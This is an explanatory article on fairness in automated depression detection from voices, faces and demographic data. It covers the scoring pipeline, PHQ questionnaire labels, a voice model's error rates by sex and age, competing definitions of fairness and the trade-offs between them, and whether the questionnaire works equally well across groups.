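# Fairness and bias in AI systems that infer depression and other mental-health conditions from faces, voices and demographic data

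## How does software infer depression from a voice, a face or personal details?

Automated depression detection software estimates whether a person is depressed, using a recording of the voice, a video of the face, or facts such as age, sex, ethnicity and medical history. It returns a score, and a score above a chosen level counts as a sign of depression. A clinic might then follow up with a phone call or a full interview. Researchers have built similar systems for anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, but most of the work has been on depression. All of these systems make mistakes. Fairness depends on whether those mistakes affect some groups more than others, for example by sex, age or language.

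Some 280 million people live with depression. Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues (2026) report in *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* that about a third of people with depression receive treatment, and only 17% in low-income countries. Software that infers depression from a voice is appealing because diagnosis takes a clinician's time and microphones cost little.

Universities and hospitals produce much of the published work. *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* (Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan at a university hospital in Navarre, Spain, to record 25 patients with moderate or severe depression at five monthly visits and 50 healthy people once. The researchers began recruiting in May 2026 and expect to report results in 2028. Start-ups have tried to sell voice-based depression detection to clinics, telehealth services and insurers,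 which already speak to patients over lines they can record. One of these start-ups, Kintsugi, has closed. Employers also hold recorded calls and video interviews, but some laws restrict what they may infer from them.

### From a minute of speech to a score

Suppose a woman talks to a laptop for one minute about her week. She and her scores are invented, but the processing steps are ordinary.

The quality of the recording limits the accuracy of every later step. Zabalza-Zudaire and colleagues place a microphone no more than 20 cm from the mouth, in a quiet room, and save the sound uncompressed. Software separates the patient's speech from the interviewer's, and a person checks the result. The researchers would not use the woman's recording in their main analysis, because they require at least two minutes of the patient's own speech. They also acknowledge that their affordable microphone may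 make some sensitive measures less precise, including jitter and shimmer, the small irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next.

Next the software converts the sound to numbers. One way is to measure acoustic features that speech scientists defined in advance. *E-DAIC Depression Database*, the manual for a public collection of interviews from the University of Southern California, lists a standard set of 88 such features, which cover pitch, loudness, voice quality and the spread of energy across frequencies. The software can also measure speaking rate and the share of time spent silent.

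For video, a program called OpenFace estimates the intensity of 17 facial action units in every frame. Action units are coded movements of facial muscles, such as the one that raises the corners of the mouth in a smile. At 30 frames a second, a minute of video yields 1,800 frames and 30,600 intensities, which the software then has to summarize over short stretches.

The alternative is to let a neural network produce the features. The software draws the sound as a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other and energy as brightness. It cuts the picture into overlapping four-second windows, one starting every second, and feeds each into a network already trained on ordinary images. It then uses the activations in one of the network's last layers, a long list of numbers, as the features. Nobody chose these numbers for their link with depression, and it is hard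 to tell what each one measures. They may well reflect the speaker's sex, age, accent and microphone along with mood. Engineers can also train a network directly on depression labels, as Bailey and Plumbley (2020) did in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, using pieces of speech just under four seconds long.

A model now weighs the numbers. A simple choice, and the main one in the Navarre study, is logistic regression:

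p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature, measured in standard deviations from the average. Each b is a weight, and p is the score, between 0 and 1. Suppose the woman pauses more than average (+1.5), varies her pitch less (−1.0) and smiles a little less (−0.5), and the weights are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.6, with a constant of −1.2. Then z = −1.2 + 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and p is about 0.67. The system flags her if the threshold is 0.5 but doesn't if it is 0.7. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many ill people the system may miss to reduce false alarms among healthy people.

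Personal details need almost none of this processing, since age or sex can enter the formula directly as an x. Unlike a recording, though, age and sex contain nothing about how a particular person is doing. A model that has only these two details gives every 40-year-old woman the same score, which at best is the base rate, the share of 40-year-old women who are depressed. Medical records contain more detail. The Navarre team, for example, notes previous episodes, family psychiatric history, employment and current drugs, mainly to describe its patients and adjust its comparisons. But a record holds only what somebody wrote down, so a person who never saw a doctor about low mood can look healthy in it.

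### The questionnaire that supplies the answers

The weights come from training. Engineers collect recordings of many people, attach a label to each person, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The label is usually the person's result on the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9, two versions of the Patient Health Questionnaire.

On both the PHQ-8 and the PHQ-9, people rate how often they have had each problem over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". The PHQ-8 has eight problems: little interest or pleasure, low mood, bad sleep, tiredness, changed appetite, a sense of failure, trouble concentrating, and unusual slowness or restlessness. The PHQ-9 adds thoughts of death or self-harm. Totals run from 0 to 24 on the PHQ-8 and from 0 to 27 on the PHQ-9. On both, mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression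 start at 5, 10, 15 and 20, and people who score 10 or more are usually labelled "depressed".

The woman at the laptop might answer 2 for interest, 1 for mood, 3 for sleep, 3 for tiredness, 1 for appetite, 0 for failure, 1 for concentration and 0 for slowness. Her total would be 11, and a training set would label her as depressed. If she had marked her tiredness as 1 instead of 3, her total would be 9 and the label would change to not depressed, even though her voice was the same.

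A score of 11 is not a diagnosis either. Major depression requires at least five of the symptoms on more than half the days, which means 2 points or more for each, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. She has three. A clinician would also rule out a physical cause, normal bereavement and a past manic episode before diagnosing major depression. The questionnaire is a screening tool that picks out people worth interviewing. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) gives a rough idea of how screening results differ from diagnoses. In a telephone survey of 198,678 people in the United States, 17,040 scored 10 or more. Of these, 49.7% met the criteria for major depression and another 23.9% those for a lesser depressive disorder, while 3.5% had no sign of either disorder or of its core symptoms. Even this comparison only applies a stricter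 rule to the same questionnaire answers, without an interview. It is also uncertain whether equally ill people from different groups give the same answers.

### Counting hits and false alarms

To check the PHQ-9 against interviews, mental health professionals telephoned 580 American primary-care patients within 48 hours of their filling in the questionnaire and judged, without seeing the scores, who had major depression.

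| | Major depression | No major depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 10 or more | 36 | 67 | 103 |
| Scored below 10 | 5 | 472 | 477 |
| Total | 41 | 539 | 580 |

Four measures follow from the table. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags: 36 of 41, or 88%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears: 472 of 539, also 88%. The base rate is 41 of 580, or 7%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and here it is only 36 of 103, or 35%. (Of the 67 false alarms, 34 had another depressive disorder, so not all of them were well.)

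The last figure is low because healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 13 to 1 in this clinic, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. In a specialist service where 30% of patients have major depression, the same test, with sensitivity and specificity still at 88%, would have a positive predictive value of 76%. If two groups have different base rates, a flag from the same test is therefore more likely to be correct in the group with the higher rate.

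Accuracy, the share of all people whom a system classifies correctly, hides most of this. A program that labelled all 580 patients as not having major depression, without assessing any of them, would be right 93% of the time but would miss everyone who had it. Even a program that reproduced the PHQ-9 result perfectly from a voice, which no one has managed, would be wrong about major depression in two of every three patients it flagged in that clinic.

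### Why depression might show, and how faintly

It is reasonable to look for depression in speech and movement. Speaking draws on muscle control, thought and emotion, and depression can disturb each of them. The questionnaire also lists slow movement or speech as a symptom. One would therefore expect longer pauses, slower talk and a flatter tone and face. Earlier studies summarised in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019) reported much of this: lower pitch over a narrower range, slower speech, more articulation errors, a lower gaze, and weaker, shorter smiles.

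These are differences between group averages, though, and individual signs look weak when studies are pooled. Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues searched seven databases and found 17 eligible studies of voice and depression, but only six reported average pitch in a form that could be pooled. In those six, people with depression spoke 1.82 Hz lower on average than the comparison groups, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.56). The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of roughly 6 Hz, so the true difference could be anywhere from 8 Hz lower to 4 Hz higher. For comparison, healthy women in one of the reviewed studies averaged 225 Hz and healthy men 141 Hz. The direction of the difference also varied between studies. Depressed patients had lower voices than controls in an American sample (142 Hz against 151 Hz) but higher voices in an Iranian sample of women (215 Hz against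 206 Hz).

However, the pooled figure is a poor test. The reviewers rated eight of the 17 studies methodologically weak and only one strong, and one of the studies with pitch data compared healthy volunteers with people who had rheumatoid arthritis. The figure also covers only average pitch, not pauses or speaking rate, which are more directly linked to slowing.

In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues tested a wider range of signs, using eleven voice measures that had seemed promising in earlier work. Their larger American dataset included about 770 people with depression scores, 100 of them above the cut-off. The strongest correlation with depression was −0.08, for speaking rate; for variability of pitch it was −0.05. Combining the measures hardly helped. Logistic regression reached a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 59%, little better than chance. A random forest,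 which takes a vote among many decision trees, had an accuracy of 78% but identified only 14% of the depressed people. These results count against any claim that depression has a plain acoustic signature, but they don't rule out a usable signal elsewhere, because the participants came from specialty clinics, where other illnesses may have altered their voices. The signs are not specific to depression either, since Parkinson's disease produces some of the same changes in the voice, as Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues point out.

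### The interviews behind much of the research

Sha and colleagues re-examined 25 studies of depression detection from audio, and 20 of them used the same set of recordings, DAIC-WOZ. Much of the research on fairness also uses it. DAIC-WOZ belongs to a larger collection that Gratch, Artstein and colleagues describe in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (2014). They interviewed both distressed and non-distressed people, partly to build an automated interviewer. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, participants sat before a screen and talked with an animated character called Ellie. A human interviewer in another room controlled Ellie, according to *AVEC 2016* (2016), the paper for a research competition that used the data, which is why the name includes "WOZ", for "Wizard of Oz".

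DAIC-WOZ has 189 such interviews, each 7 to 35 minutes long, with labels from the PHQ-8. Bailey and Plumbley report that 107 interviews are for training, 35 for validation (checking a model during development) and 47 for the final test. In the training interviews, 31 people are labelled as depressed and 76 are not. Researchers receive the audio, but to protect privacy they get only extracted measurements of the face, so outsiders can't check the video to see whether the software read a face correctly.

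The extended version, E-DAIC, has 275 participants and 73 hours of interviews. Ringeval and colleagues divided the participants into training, development and test sets of 163, 56 and 56. They kept the mix of ages, genders and PHQ-8 scores similar across the three sets, but do not mention ethnicity. Software ran Ellie without human help in all 56 test interviews, while the other two sets also include interviews in which a human controlled Ellie. The organisers chose this split because they suspected that a human controller might steer the conversation towards moments in which depression shows. A system may therefore do worse on the test set because the interview style is different.

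Heavy reuse of such a small dataset causes problems. Sha and colleagues found that 12 of the 25 studies they examined had let information from the test data into training, or were at high risk of it, mostly because the same speakers appeared in both. A model can then identify the speaker and reproduce the label it was trained on. In their own experiment, letting speakers appear in both raised sensitivity from 42% to 60%, while specificity stayed at 68%. The small sample also limits careful studies. The validation part of DAIC-WOZ includes 12 depressed people, so one more or one fewer correct detection changes the measured sensitivity by eight percentage points, and comparing groups requires dividing those 12 further.

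## What does it mean for a depression detector to be unfair?

A depression detector can miss more depressed people in one group and raise more false alarms in another, and definitions of fairness differ in which of these errors they count. A study of a voice model by the start-up Kintsugi is useful for comparing the definitions because it reports errors by sex, age and ethnicity for thousands of people, whereas the DAIC-WOZ test set has 47.

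Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media. They paid each person $5 to fill in the PHQ-9 and answer the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds. Of 85,530 people who enrolled, 14,898 met the entry rules and sent a usable recording. The researchers trained the model on 10,442 of them and validated it on the other 4,456. The labels use the usual PHQ-9 cut-off of 10. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held equity in it.

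The model returns a score between 0 and 1. Above 0.5631 it reports signs of depression, below 0.4449 it reports none, and in between it recommends further evaluation. This middle band included 920 people, about 20% of the validation set, and the published error rates exclude them. For the other 3,536, sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity 73.5%. These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance. If about 45% of the people in the middle band were depressed, as in the sample as a whole, the model reported signs of depression in only about 57% of all depressed participants. In the supplement, Mazur and colleagues give the middle band's average PHQ-9 score as 9.7 with a standard deviation of 6.1, almost as wide a spread as in the whole sample, so these people were not all borderline cases.

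| Group | Sensitivity, % (95% interval) | Specificity, % (95% interval) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.0 (71.4–76.5) | 68.9 (66.2–71.4) | 71.5 |
| Men | 59.3 (54.0–64.4) | 83.9 (80.8–86.7) | 71.6 |
| Under 60 | 71.9 (69.5–74.2) | 71.8 (69.6–73.9) | 71.9 |
| 60 and over | 63.4 (54.3–71.9) | 86.8 (81.6–91.0) | 75.1 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4 (60.7–73.7) | 77.5 (72.8–81.8) | 72.5 |
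| Black or African American | 72.4 (64.0–79.8) | 75.9 (69.3–81.7) | 74.2 |
| Hispanic or Latine | 80.3 (72.6–86.6) | 68.6 (60.1–76.3) | 74.5 |
| White | 70.7 (67.7–73.5) | 72.8 (70.0–75.4) | 71.8 |

The model missed 41% of depressed men and 26% of depressed women. It also wrongly flagged 31% of women and 16% of men who were not depressed. The 15-point gap in sensitivity has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The depressed people the model missed, men and women combined, had an average PHQ-9 score of 14.2, near the top of the moderate range. Mazur and colleagues argue that the sensitivity for men is still within the range of existing depression questionnaires, which they put at 60% to 90%, but at 59.3% it is just below that range.

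People aged 60 or over show the same pattern as men, with lower sensitivity and higher specificity, but the interval for their sensitivity is almost 18 points wide. The differences between ethnic groups are even less certain. Hispanic or Latine participants had the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity of the four groups, and Asian or Pacific Islander participants had the reverse. The gap in sensitivity between them is 13 points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22. With four groups, there are also six pairs in which a gap could appear by chance. The study has no separate results for Native Americans, who made up 1.3% of the validation set, or for combinations such as older Black men.

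### Why the threshold may explain the gap

A higher threshold lowers a detector's sensitivity and raises its specificity, so its error rates can be very different at two thresholds even when it is equally good at telling ill people from well people. The average of sensitivity and specificity, shown in the last column of the table, roughly measures that underlying ability. It is almost identical for women (71.5) and men (71.6). If the gap between the sexes arose simply because the model was worse at detecting depression in men's voices, we would expect a lower average for men.

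The thresholds were the same for both sexes, so the more likely explanation is that men's scores run lower. Suppose the scores of depressed and non-depressed people follow bell curves of equal width. The published rates then put the two averages about 1.1 standard deviations apart for women and 1.2 for men, so the model separates depressed from non-depressed men at least as well as it separates the two groups of women. But depressed men score about 0.4 standard deviations below depressed women, and non-depressed men about 0.5 below non-depressed women, which makes the same threshold stricter for men.

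This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Two detectors can have the same average at one threshold and differ at others, and leaving out the undecided fifth could distort the comparison, even though it includes similar shares of women (21%) and men (20%). Mazur and colleagues offer two explanations. The model had less chance to learn how depressed men sound because only 27% of the training voices were male, or it may have learned to treat a masculine voice as a sign of health. A shift in men's scores fits the second explanation better. A shift would also be easier to fix, since a separate threshold for men might close much of the gap.

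Individual scores would show whether a model ranks men less accurately or only scores them lower, and for a later model they are public. When Kintsugi closed, its founder, Grace Chang, announced in *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter* that the company would release its work. The release includes *dam-dataset*, a table of model scores with each speaker's PHQ-9 answers, sex, age and ethnicity. Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026), in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, report a sensitivity and specificity of 71% for this later model on about 5,000 people, without a breakdown by group. They chose thresholds that make the two rates equal across the whole sample, but sensitivity could still be higher than specificity for one sex and lower for the other. The model's documentation, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, warns only that the model may have biases related to language, accent or demographic representation.

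### Five definitions applied to the same errors

Just over 45% of participants in the Kintsugi sample were above the cut-off for depression, an unusually high share, because people who feel low are more likely to volunteer for such a study. The table below shows what the error rates would mean in ordinary screening, assuming that 10% of women and 6% of men are depressed. It covers 1,000 people of each sex to whom the model gives a definite answer. The percentages are illustrative, but a higher rate among women is realistic. *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction* (Cameron, Cheong and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which American women were nearly twice as likely as men to show signs of depression.

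| | 1,000 women | 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed and flagged | 74 | 36 |
| Depressed but missed | 26 | 24 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 280 | 151 |
| Not depressed and cleared | 620 | 789 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 21% | 19% |
| Share of all answers that are correct | 69% | 82% |

Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in every group. With the vertical bar read as "given that", the condition is:

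P(flagged | depressed, woman) = P(flagged | depressed, man)

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines a standard of fairness called equal opportunity. A depression detector fails this standard if it is more likely to notice depression in a depressed woman than in a depressed man. Kintsugi's model fails it because it detects 74.0% of depressed women and 59.3% of depressed men.

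Equalised odds requires equal sensitivity and also equal specificity, which adds a second condition:

P(flagged | not depressed, woman) = P(flagged | not depressed, man)

Healthy women can now complain too, since the model flags them almost twice as often as healthy men.

Equal accuracy compares the share of answers that are correct:

accuracy for women − accuracy for men = 0

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the size of this difference. Cameron and colleagues compare average errors instead, which is equivalent for yes-or-no answers. Both measures treat a system as unfair when it is wrong more often about one group. In the table, accuracy is 13 points higher for men, because the model clears most healthy men, and they outnumber the depressed men it misses. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that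 women are at a disadvantage, even though the model's sensitivity is lower for men.

Disparate impact is the ratio of the two groups' rates of being flagged:

P(flagged | woman) / P(flagged | man)

A ratio of 1, known as statistical parity, means that the system flags both groups equally often. Here the ratio is 354 to 187, or 1.9. The complaint is that the system flags women more often, whatever the reason.

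Calibration within groups concerns the meaning of a score:

P(depressed | score s, woman) = P(depressed | score s, man) = s

If 100 women and 100 men all have a score of 0.3, about 30 in each group should be depressed. The complaint when this fails is that the same score carries a different risk for women and men. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that whoever acts on the scores then has an incentive to treat women and men with the same score differently.

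Mazur and colleagues don't report whether their scores are calibrated. A cruder check is predictive parity, which requires the same positive predictive value in each group. The model nearly meets this standard, at 21% and 19%. The match doesn't depend on the assumed base rates, since the published figures imply values of about 69% for women and 68% for men in the study's own sample, where depression was far more common. A doctor who followed up the model's flags would find them about equally reliable for women and men, but couldn't tell from them that the model misses four in ten depressed men.

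Researchers also have to decide how much inequality to tolerate. Cheong, Bangar and colleagues (2025), in *U-Fair*, express each criterion as the ratio of women's results to men's and accept anything from 0.80 to 1.20. By that rule, the model in the table passes on accuracy (0.84) but fails on sensitivity (1.25) and disparate impact (1.9). Their own system, tested on DAIC-WOZ, passes on flags (1.06) and accuracy (0.95) but fails on sensitivity (1.46), so a paper that reported only the first two could have called it fair.

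### Why equal flagging is a doubtful target

Studies of depression detection often report disparate impact, the ratio of the rates at which two groups are flagged, and Hu and colleagues count values closer to 1 as fairer. Yet if 10% of women and 6% of men are depressed, a perfect detector flags 100 of every 1,000 women and 60 of every 1,000 men, so its disparate impact is 1.67. It would be unfair under the rule that accepts values from 0.80 to 1.20. To reach a ratio of 1 by flagging 80 in each group, it would have to miss 20 depressed women and flag 20 healthy men, which would benefit no one in either group.

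The ratio that a perfect detector would get also depends on who is in the data. Hu and colleagues combined the DAIC-WOZ training and validation interviews, in which 24 of 63 women and 19 of 79 men are depressed, so a perfect detector would score 1.58. On the test interviews, where 7 of 24 women and 7 of 23 men are depressed, it would score 0.96. A target of 1 is therefore reasonable on that test set, but reaching it does not show that a system would flag the right numbers of women and men in a clinic.

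The ratio can still be worth reporting, because every other definition above assumes the labels are correct. If the questionnaire overstates depression in one group, a system can satisfy all of those definitions by copying the mistake. Disparate impact doesn't use the labels, so a high value is at least a reason to ask where the difference comes from. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that equal selection suits hiring or university admission, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. Screening for an illness, however, is meant to find the people who have it, so it is more informative to compare the ratio of flags with the ratio of base rates. In the illustration, the model's ratio of 1.9 exceeds the true ratio of 1.67, so the model exaggerates the difference between the sexes.

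### Why the other definitions conflict

Even after dropping disparate impact, a designer cannot meet all the remaining criteria. This conflict became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and because these rates differed, a score that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce different error rates.

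The argument needs only the definitions. Write p for a group's base rate. The share of the group that is depressed and flagged is p × sensitivity, and the share that is flagged without being depressed is (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Dividing the first share by the sum of both gives the positive predictive value (PPV), which rearranges to Chouldechova's equation:

1 − specificity = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

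Suppose that a system has the same sensitivity and the same positive predictive value for women and men. The rates of false alarms among healthy women and healthy men then differ only by the factor p / (1 − p), where p is the group's base rate of depression. This factor is 0.111 for women if their base rate is 10%, and 0.064 for men if theirs is 6%, so the rate for women must be 1.74 times the rate for men. Equalised odds and predictive parity therefore can't both hold when base rates differ, except in degenerate cases such as a system that raises no false alarms at all.

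Equalised odds would hold exactly if the model had the same error rates for men as for women, a sensitivity of 74.0% and a specificity of 68.9%. Among 1,000 men, it would then find 44 of the 60 with depression instead of 36, but it would also flag 292 men without depression instead of 151. Only 13% of the men flagged would be depressed, against 21% of the women flagged. To raise the men's figure to 21% while keeping sensitivity at 74%, the model would need a specificity of about 82% for men. Changing the threshold cannot achieve this, because the model would have to be better at recognising depression in men than in women. When a condition is rarer in one group, flags can be equally reliable in that group only if the test misses more cases there or is better at telling who has the condition.

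Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores, without any threshold. They ask for calibration within groups and for two kinds of balance: depressed women and depressed men should have the same average score, and so should healthy women and healthy men. Call these averages A for the depressed and B for the healthy. In a calibrated system the average score of a whole group equals its base rate, so in each group

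p = p × A + (1 − p) × B, or p / (1 − p) = B / (1 − A)

The right-hand side is the same for both sexes, but the left-hand side is 0.111 for women and 0.064 for men, which is a contradiction. The contradiction disappears only if the base rates are equal or if prediction is perfect, with A at 1 and B at 0. For example, if depressed people of both sexes average 0.40, calibration requires healthy women to average 0.067 and healthy men 0.038. The healthy women score higher only because depression is more common among women.

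Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. Voice models with a sensitivity and specificity around 70% are far from perfect. The results hold however the scores are produced, so they apply to a clinician's estimates as much as to software.

The theorems rule out meeting all the criteria together, but a designer can still choose any one of them, so the theorems don't excuse every gap. Nothing in the mathematics required Kintsugi's model to miss so many depressed men. Chouldechova regards fairness as a social and ethical concept, and the choice of criterion depends on what happens to the people flagged. If they are offered help, the depressed people the system misses have the most to lose, and equal sensitivity matters most. If they face suspicion or lose a job,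 the harm comes from false alarms, and healthy women have the stronger complaint.

### How many people it takes to measure a gap

Kintsugi's study can support a comparison between the sexes because its published figures imply about 1,180 depressed women and 360 depressed men among the decided cases. Most research on fairness in depression detection has far fewer. The validation part of DAIC-WOZ includes 12 depressed people, seven women and five men, according to Bailey and Plumbley. With only five men, detecting one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity for men by 20 percentage points. A system that detects three of the five has a sensitivity of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%.

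The test part, with seven depressed people of each sex, is barely better. A system that finds six of the women and four of the men has a sensitivity ratio of 1.5 and looks badly biased. If it finds one fewer woman and one more man, the ratio is 1. A study would need roughly 160 depressed people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Kintsugi's, 74% against 59%. DAIC-WOZ has 31 depressed women and 26 depressed men in total.

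Small samples can create an apparent gap between groups as well as hide a real one. *Depression Markers in Speech* (2026) tested new measures of articulation on recordings of 64 people with a clinical diagnosis of depression and 54 without. The measures performed differently for women and men, but the results were comparable once the researchers cut the number of women to 32 to match the number of men. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) groups people by age and sex, and one group contains only six women, all aged 30 or under. The system's average penalty for errors in this group ranged from 0.67 to 1.03 depending on the variant, and the researchers caution that such differences may reflect unreliable statistics.

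Even comparisons between whole systems are unreliable with so few participants. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) tested 96 versions of a depression detector on the 56 test participants of E-DAIC. The researchers then redrew the 56 at random many times, allowing repeats, to see how the ranking would change with slightly different people. The version that scored best on the original 56 came first in only 32.3% of the redraws, and it had ranked 41st on the other 219 participants. A fairness comparison on the same test set relies on even fewer people, because it has to split the 56 by sex and then look at the depressed ones alone.

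Whether a study finds bias can also depend on which model it tests. Cameron and colleagues tested seven standard types of model on transcripts from a Chinese dataset of 78 participants. Six had a disparate impact between 0.90 and 1.10, which indicates almost no bias, but the seventh had a disparate impact of 2.40, which indicates severe bias.

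## Are the depression labels equally valid for everyone?

Even a very large study can miss unfairness if its labels are less accurate for one group. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men fill in a depression questionnaire, and that 100 in each group are depressed. The questionnaire identifies 85 of the depressed women and 60 of the depressed men, with no false alarms. A voice model is then trained to reproduce these results perfectly. Measured against those labels, the model has a sensitivity of 100% for both sexes and satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds. But it misses 15 of the depressed women and 40 of the depressed men.

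A model that also recognised 20 of the 40 men whom the questionnaire missed would be better but score worse, because the evaluation would count those 20 as false alarms. The measured specificity for men would fall from 100% to 98%. Comparing a model with these labels can't reveal the problem, because the labels record the 40 men as healthy. Disparate impact would be 1.42, but a real difference in illness could produce the same figure.

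These numbers are invented. How serious this fault is in real labels depends on how people answer the questions and, where the labels are diagnoses, on how clinicians judge patients.

### How a single question can be biased

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if equally ill people from different groups get the same expected score. For a single question, or item, the condition is:

P(answer | level of depression, group) = P(answer | level of depression)

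Differential item functioning occurs when equally ill people from different groups answer an item differently. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* (Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with the PHQ-9 item on tiredness. In its survey of Amsterdam residents, 18.6% of people of Turkish origin felt tired nearly every day, against 4.9% of people of Dutch origin. The Turkish group may be more depressed, so the gap alone is not evidence of bias. The item is biased only if Turkish and Dutch people with the same level of depression tend to answer it differently, perhaps because tiredness is a more common way of expressing depression among Turkish people.

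A small difference on the tiredness item can change the label. Suppose a Dutch person and a Turkish person are equally depressed and each score 8 on the other eight items. If the Dutch person scores 1 for tiredness and the Turkish person scores 2, only the Turkish person would be labelled as depressed in a training set that uses a cutoff of 10.

Researchers can't observe a person's level of depression directly, so they estimate it from the pattern of answers to all the items. They fit a statistical model in which depression influences the answers, then require more and more of the model to be the same in every group. They first require the same items to belong together and each item to be as closely tied to depression in every group. They then require people in every group to move from one answer to the next, such as from "several days" to "more than half the days", at the same level of depression.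 Some researchers also require the remaining random variation in the answers to be equal. If the model fits much worse after one of these steps, the groups differ in that respect. A common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually treat a fall of more than 0.01 as a sign of bias.

### Large surveys find little bias in the PHQ

Galenkamp and colleagues analysed answers from 23,182 adults of Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, Ghanaian, African Surinamese and South-Asian Surinamese origin. Scores differed widely between the groups. Among men, 18.8% of the Turkish group scored 10 or more, compared with 5.8% of the Dutch group, and among women, 26.4% and 8.5% did. But the fit index never fell by more than 0.006. After accounting for depression, ethnicity explained less than 2% of the remaining variation in any item. The items also worked alike for women and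 men, and for Turkish residents who answered in Turkish or in Dutch. Galenkamp and colleagues conclude that the differences in scores probably reflect real differences in depression, and suggest discrimination and the stress of migration as possible causes.

The largest study, *Reliability and cross-country equivalence of the 8-item version* (Arias de la Torre, Vilagut and colleagues, 2023), analysed PHQ-8 answers from 258,888 people in 27 European countries. In the steps of the analysis that affect expected scores, the fit index fell by at most 0.008 between countries and 0.003 between age groups, and not at all between the sexes. *Measurement Invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) Depression Screener* (Patel, 2017) used a US national health survey of 26,202 adults and found no meaningful bias by sex, education, or race and ethnicity. The racial comparison covered white,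 Black, Mexican American and other Hispanic people, but excluded the 634 Asian respondents because the group was too small to fit the statistical model.

Some studies did find biased items. In *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale*, which used a nationally representative sample, the sleep item worked differently for women and men. *Associations of negative cognitions, emotional regulation, and depression symptoms across four continents* reports that the items on low mood and on slowness or restlessness were not equivalent across its four samples, and the researchers dropped both. The Peruvian study *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* found no bias by sex but describes an exception among Dutch patients at high risk of depression. Among those patients, poor sleep was more closely tied to depression in women,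 and loss of interest was more closely tied to it in men.

The exception among high-risk patients is a reason for caution about the large surveys. General surveys mainly cover people with few symptoms, whereas a detector has to recognise people with many. Only about 9% of Patel's sample scored 10 or more. The response rate in Amsterdam was 28%, and Galenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that people with the poorest mental health or the weakest Dutch may have been the least likely to respond. Still, the evidence is strong enough that a large gap between groups in PHQ scores shouldn't be dismissed as an artefact of one or two badly worded items.

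### What invariance tests cannot detect

An invariance test can detect an item that is out of line with the others, but not a group that under-reports every symptom. If depressed men marked all nine items a little lower than equally depressed women, the statistical model would estimate that the men were less depressed. *Assessing the dimensionality of the CES-D using multi-dimensional multi-level Rasch models* reports that women were slightly more likely than men to endorse all 20 items of another questionnaire, the Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale (CES-D). The answers alone can't show whether the women were more depressed or only more willing to report symptoms.

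The tests also can't assess symptoms that a questionnaire leaves out. Psychiatrists have proposed that some depressed men become irritable or drink heavily, and may not feel sad or admit it. Neither the PHQ-8 nor the PHQ-9 asks about irritability or alcohol, so studies of their items can't test this idea. If the idea is right, these men will have low scores however carefully researchers check the wording.

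Other questionnaires have items with a clear sex bias. *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale* compares women's and men's answers to "I had crying spells". The answers are alike when depression is low, but even the most depressed men are most likely to choose "some or a little of the time", while very depressed women tend to choose a higher answer. The PHQ has no item on crying. In *Revisiting the Geriatric Depression Scale*, women more readily endorsed four of the ten items in a short questionnaire for older people, and the difference was largest for feeling like crying. The total score still separated depressed from non-depressed people about as well in men as in women. However, a single cut-off could miss a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women if men's scores are lower overall, as they seem to be in Kintsugi's voice model.

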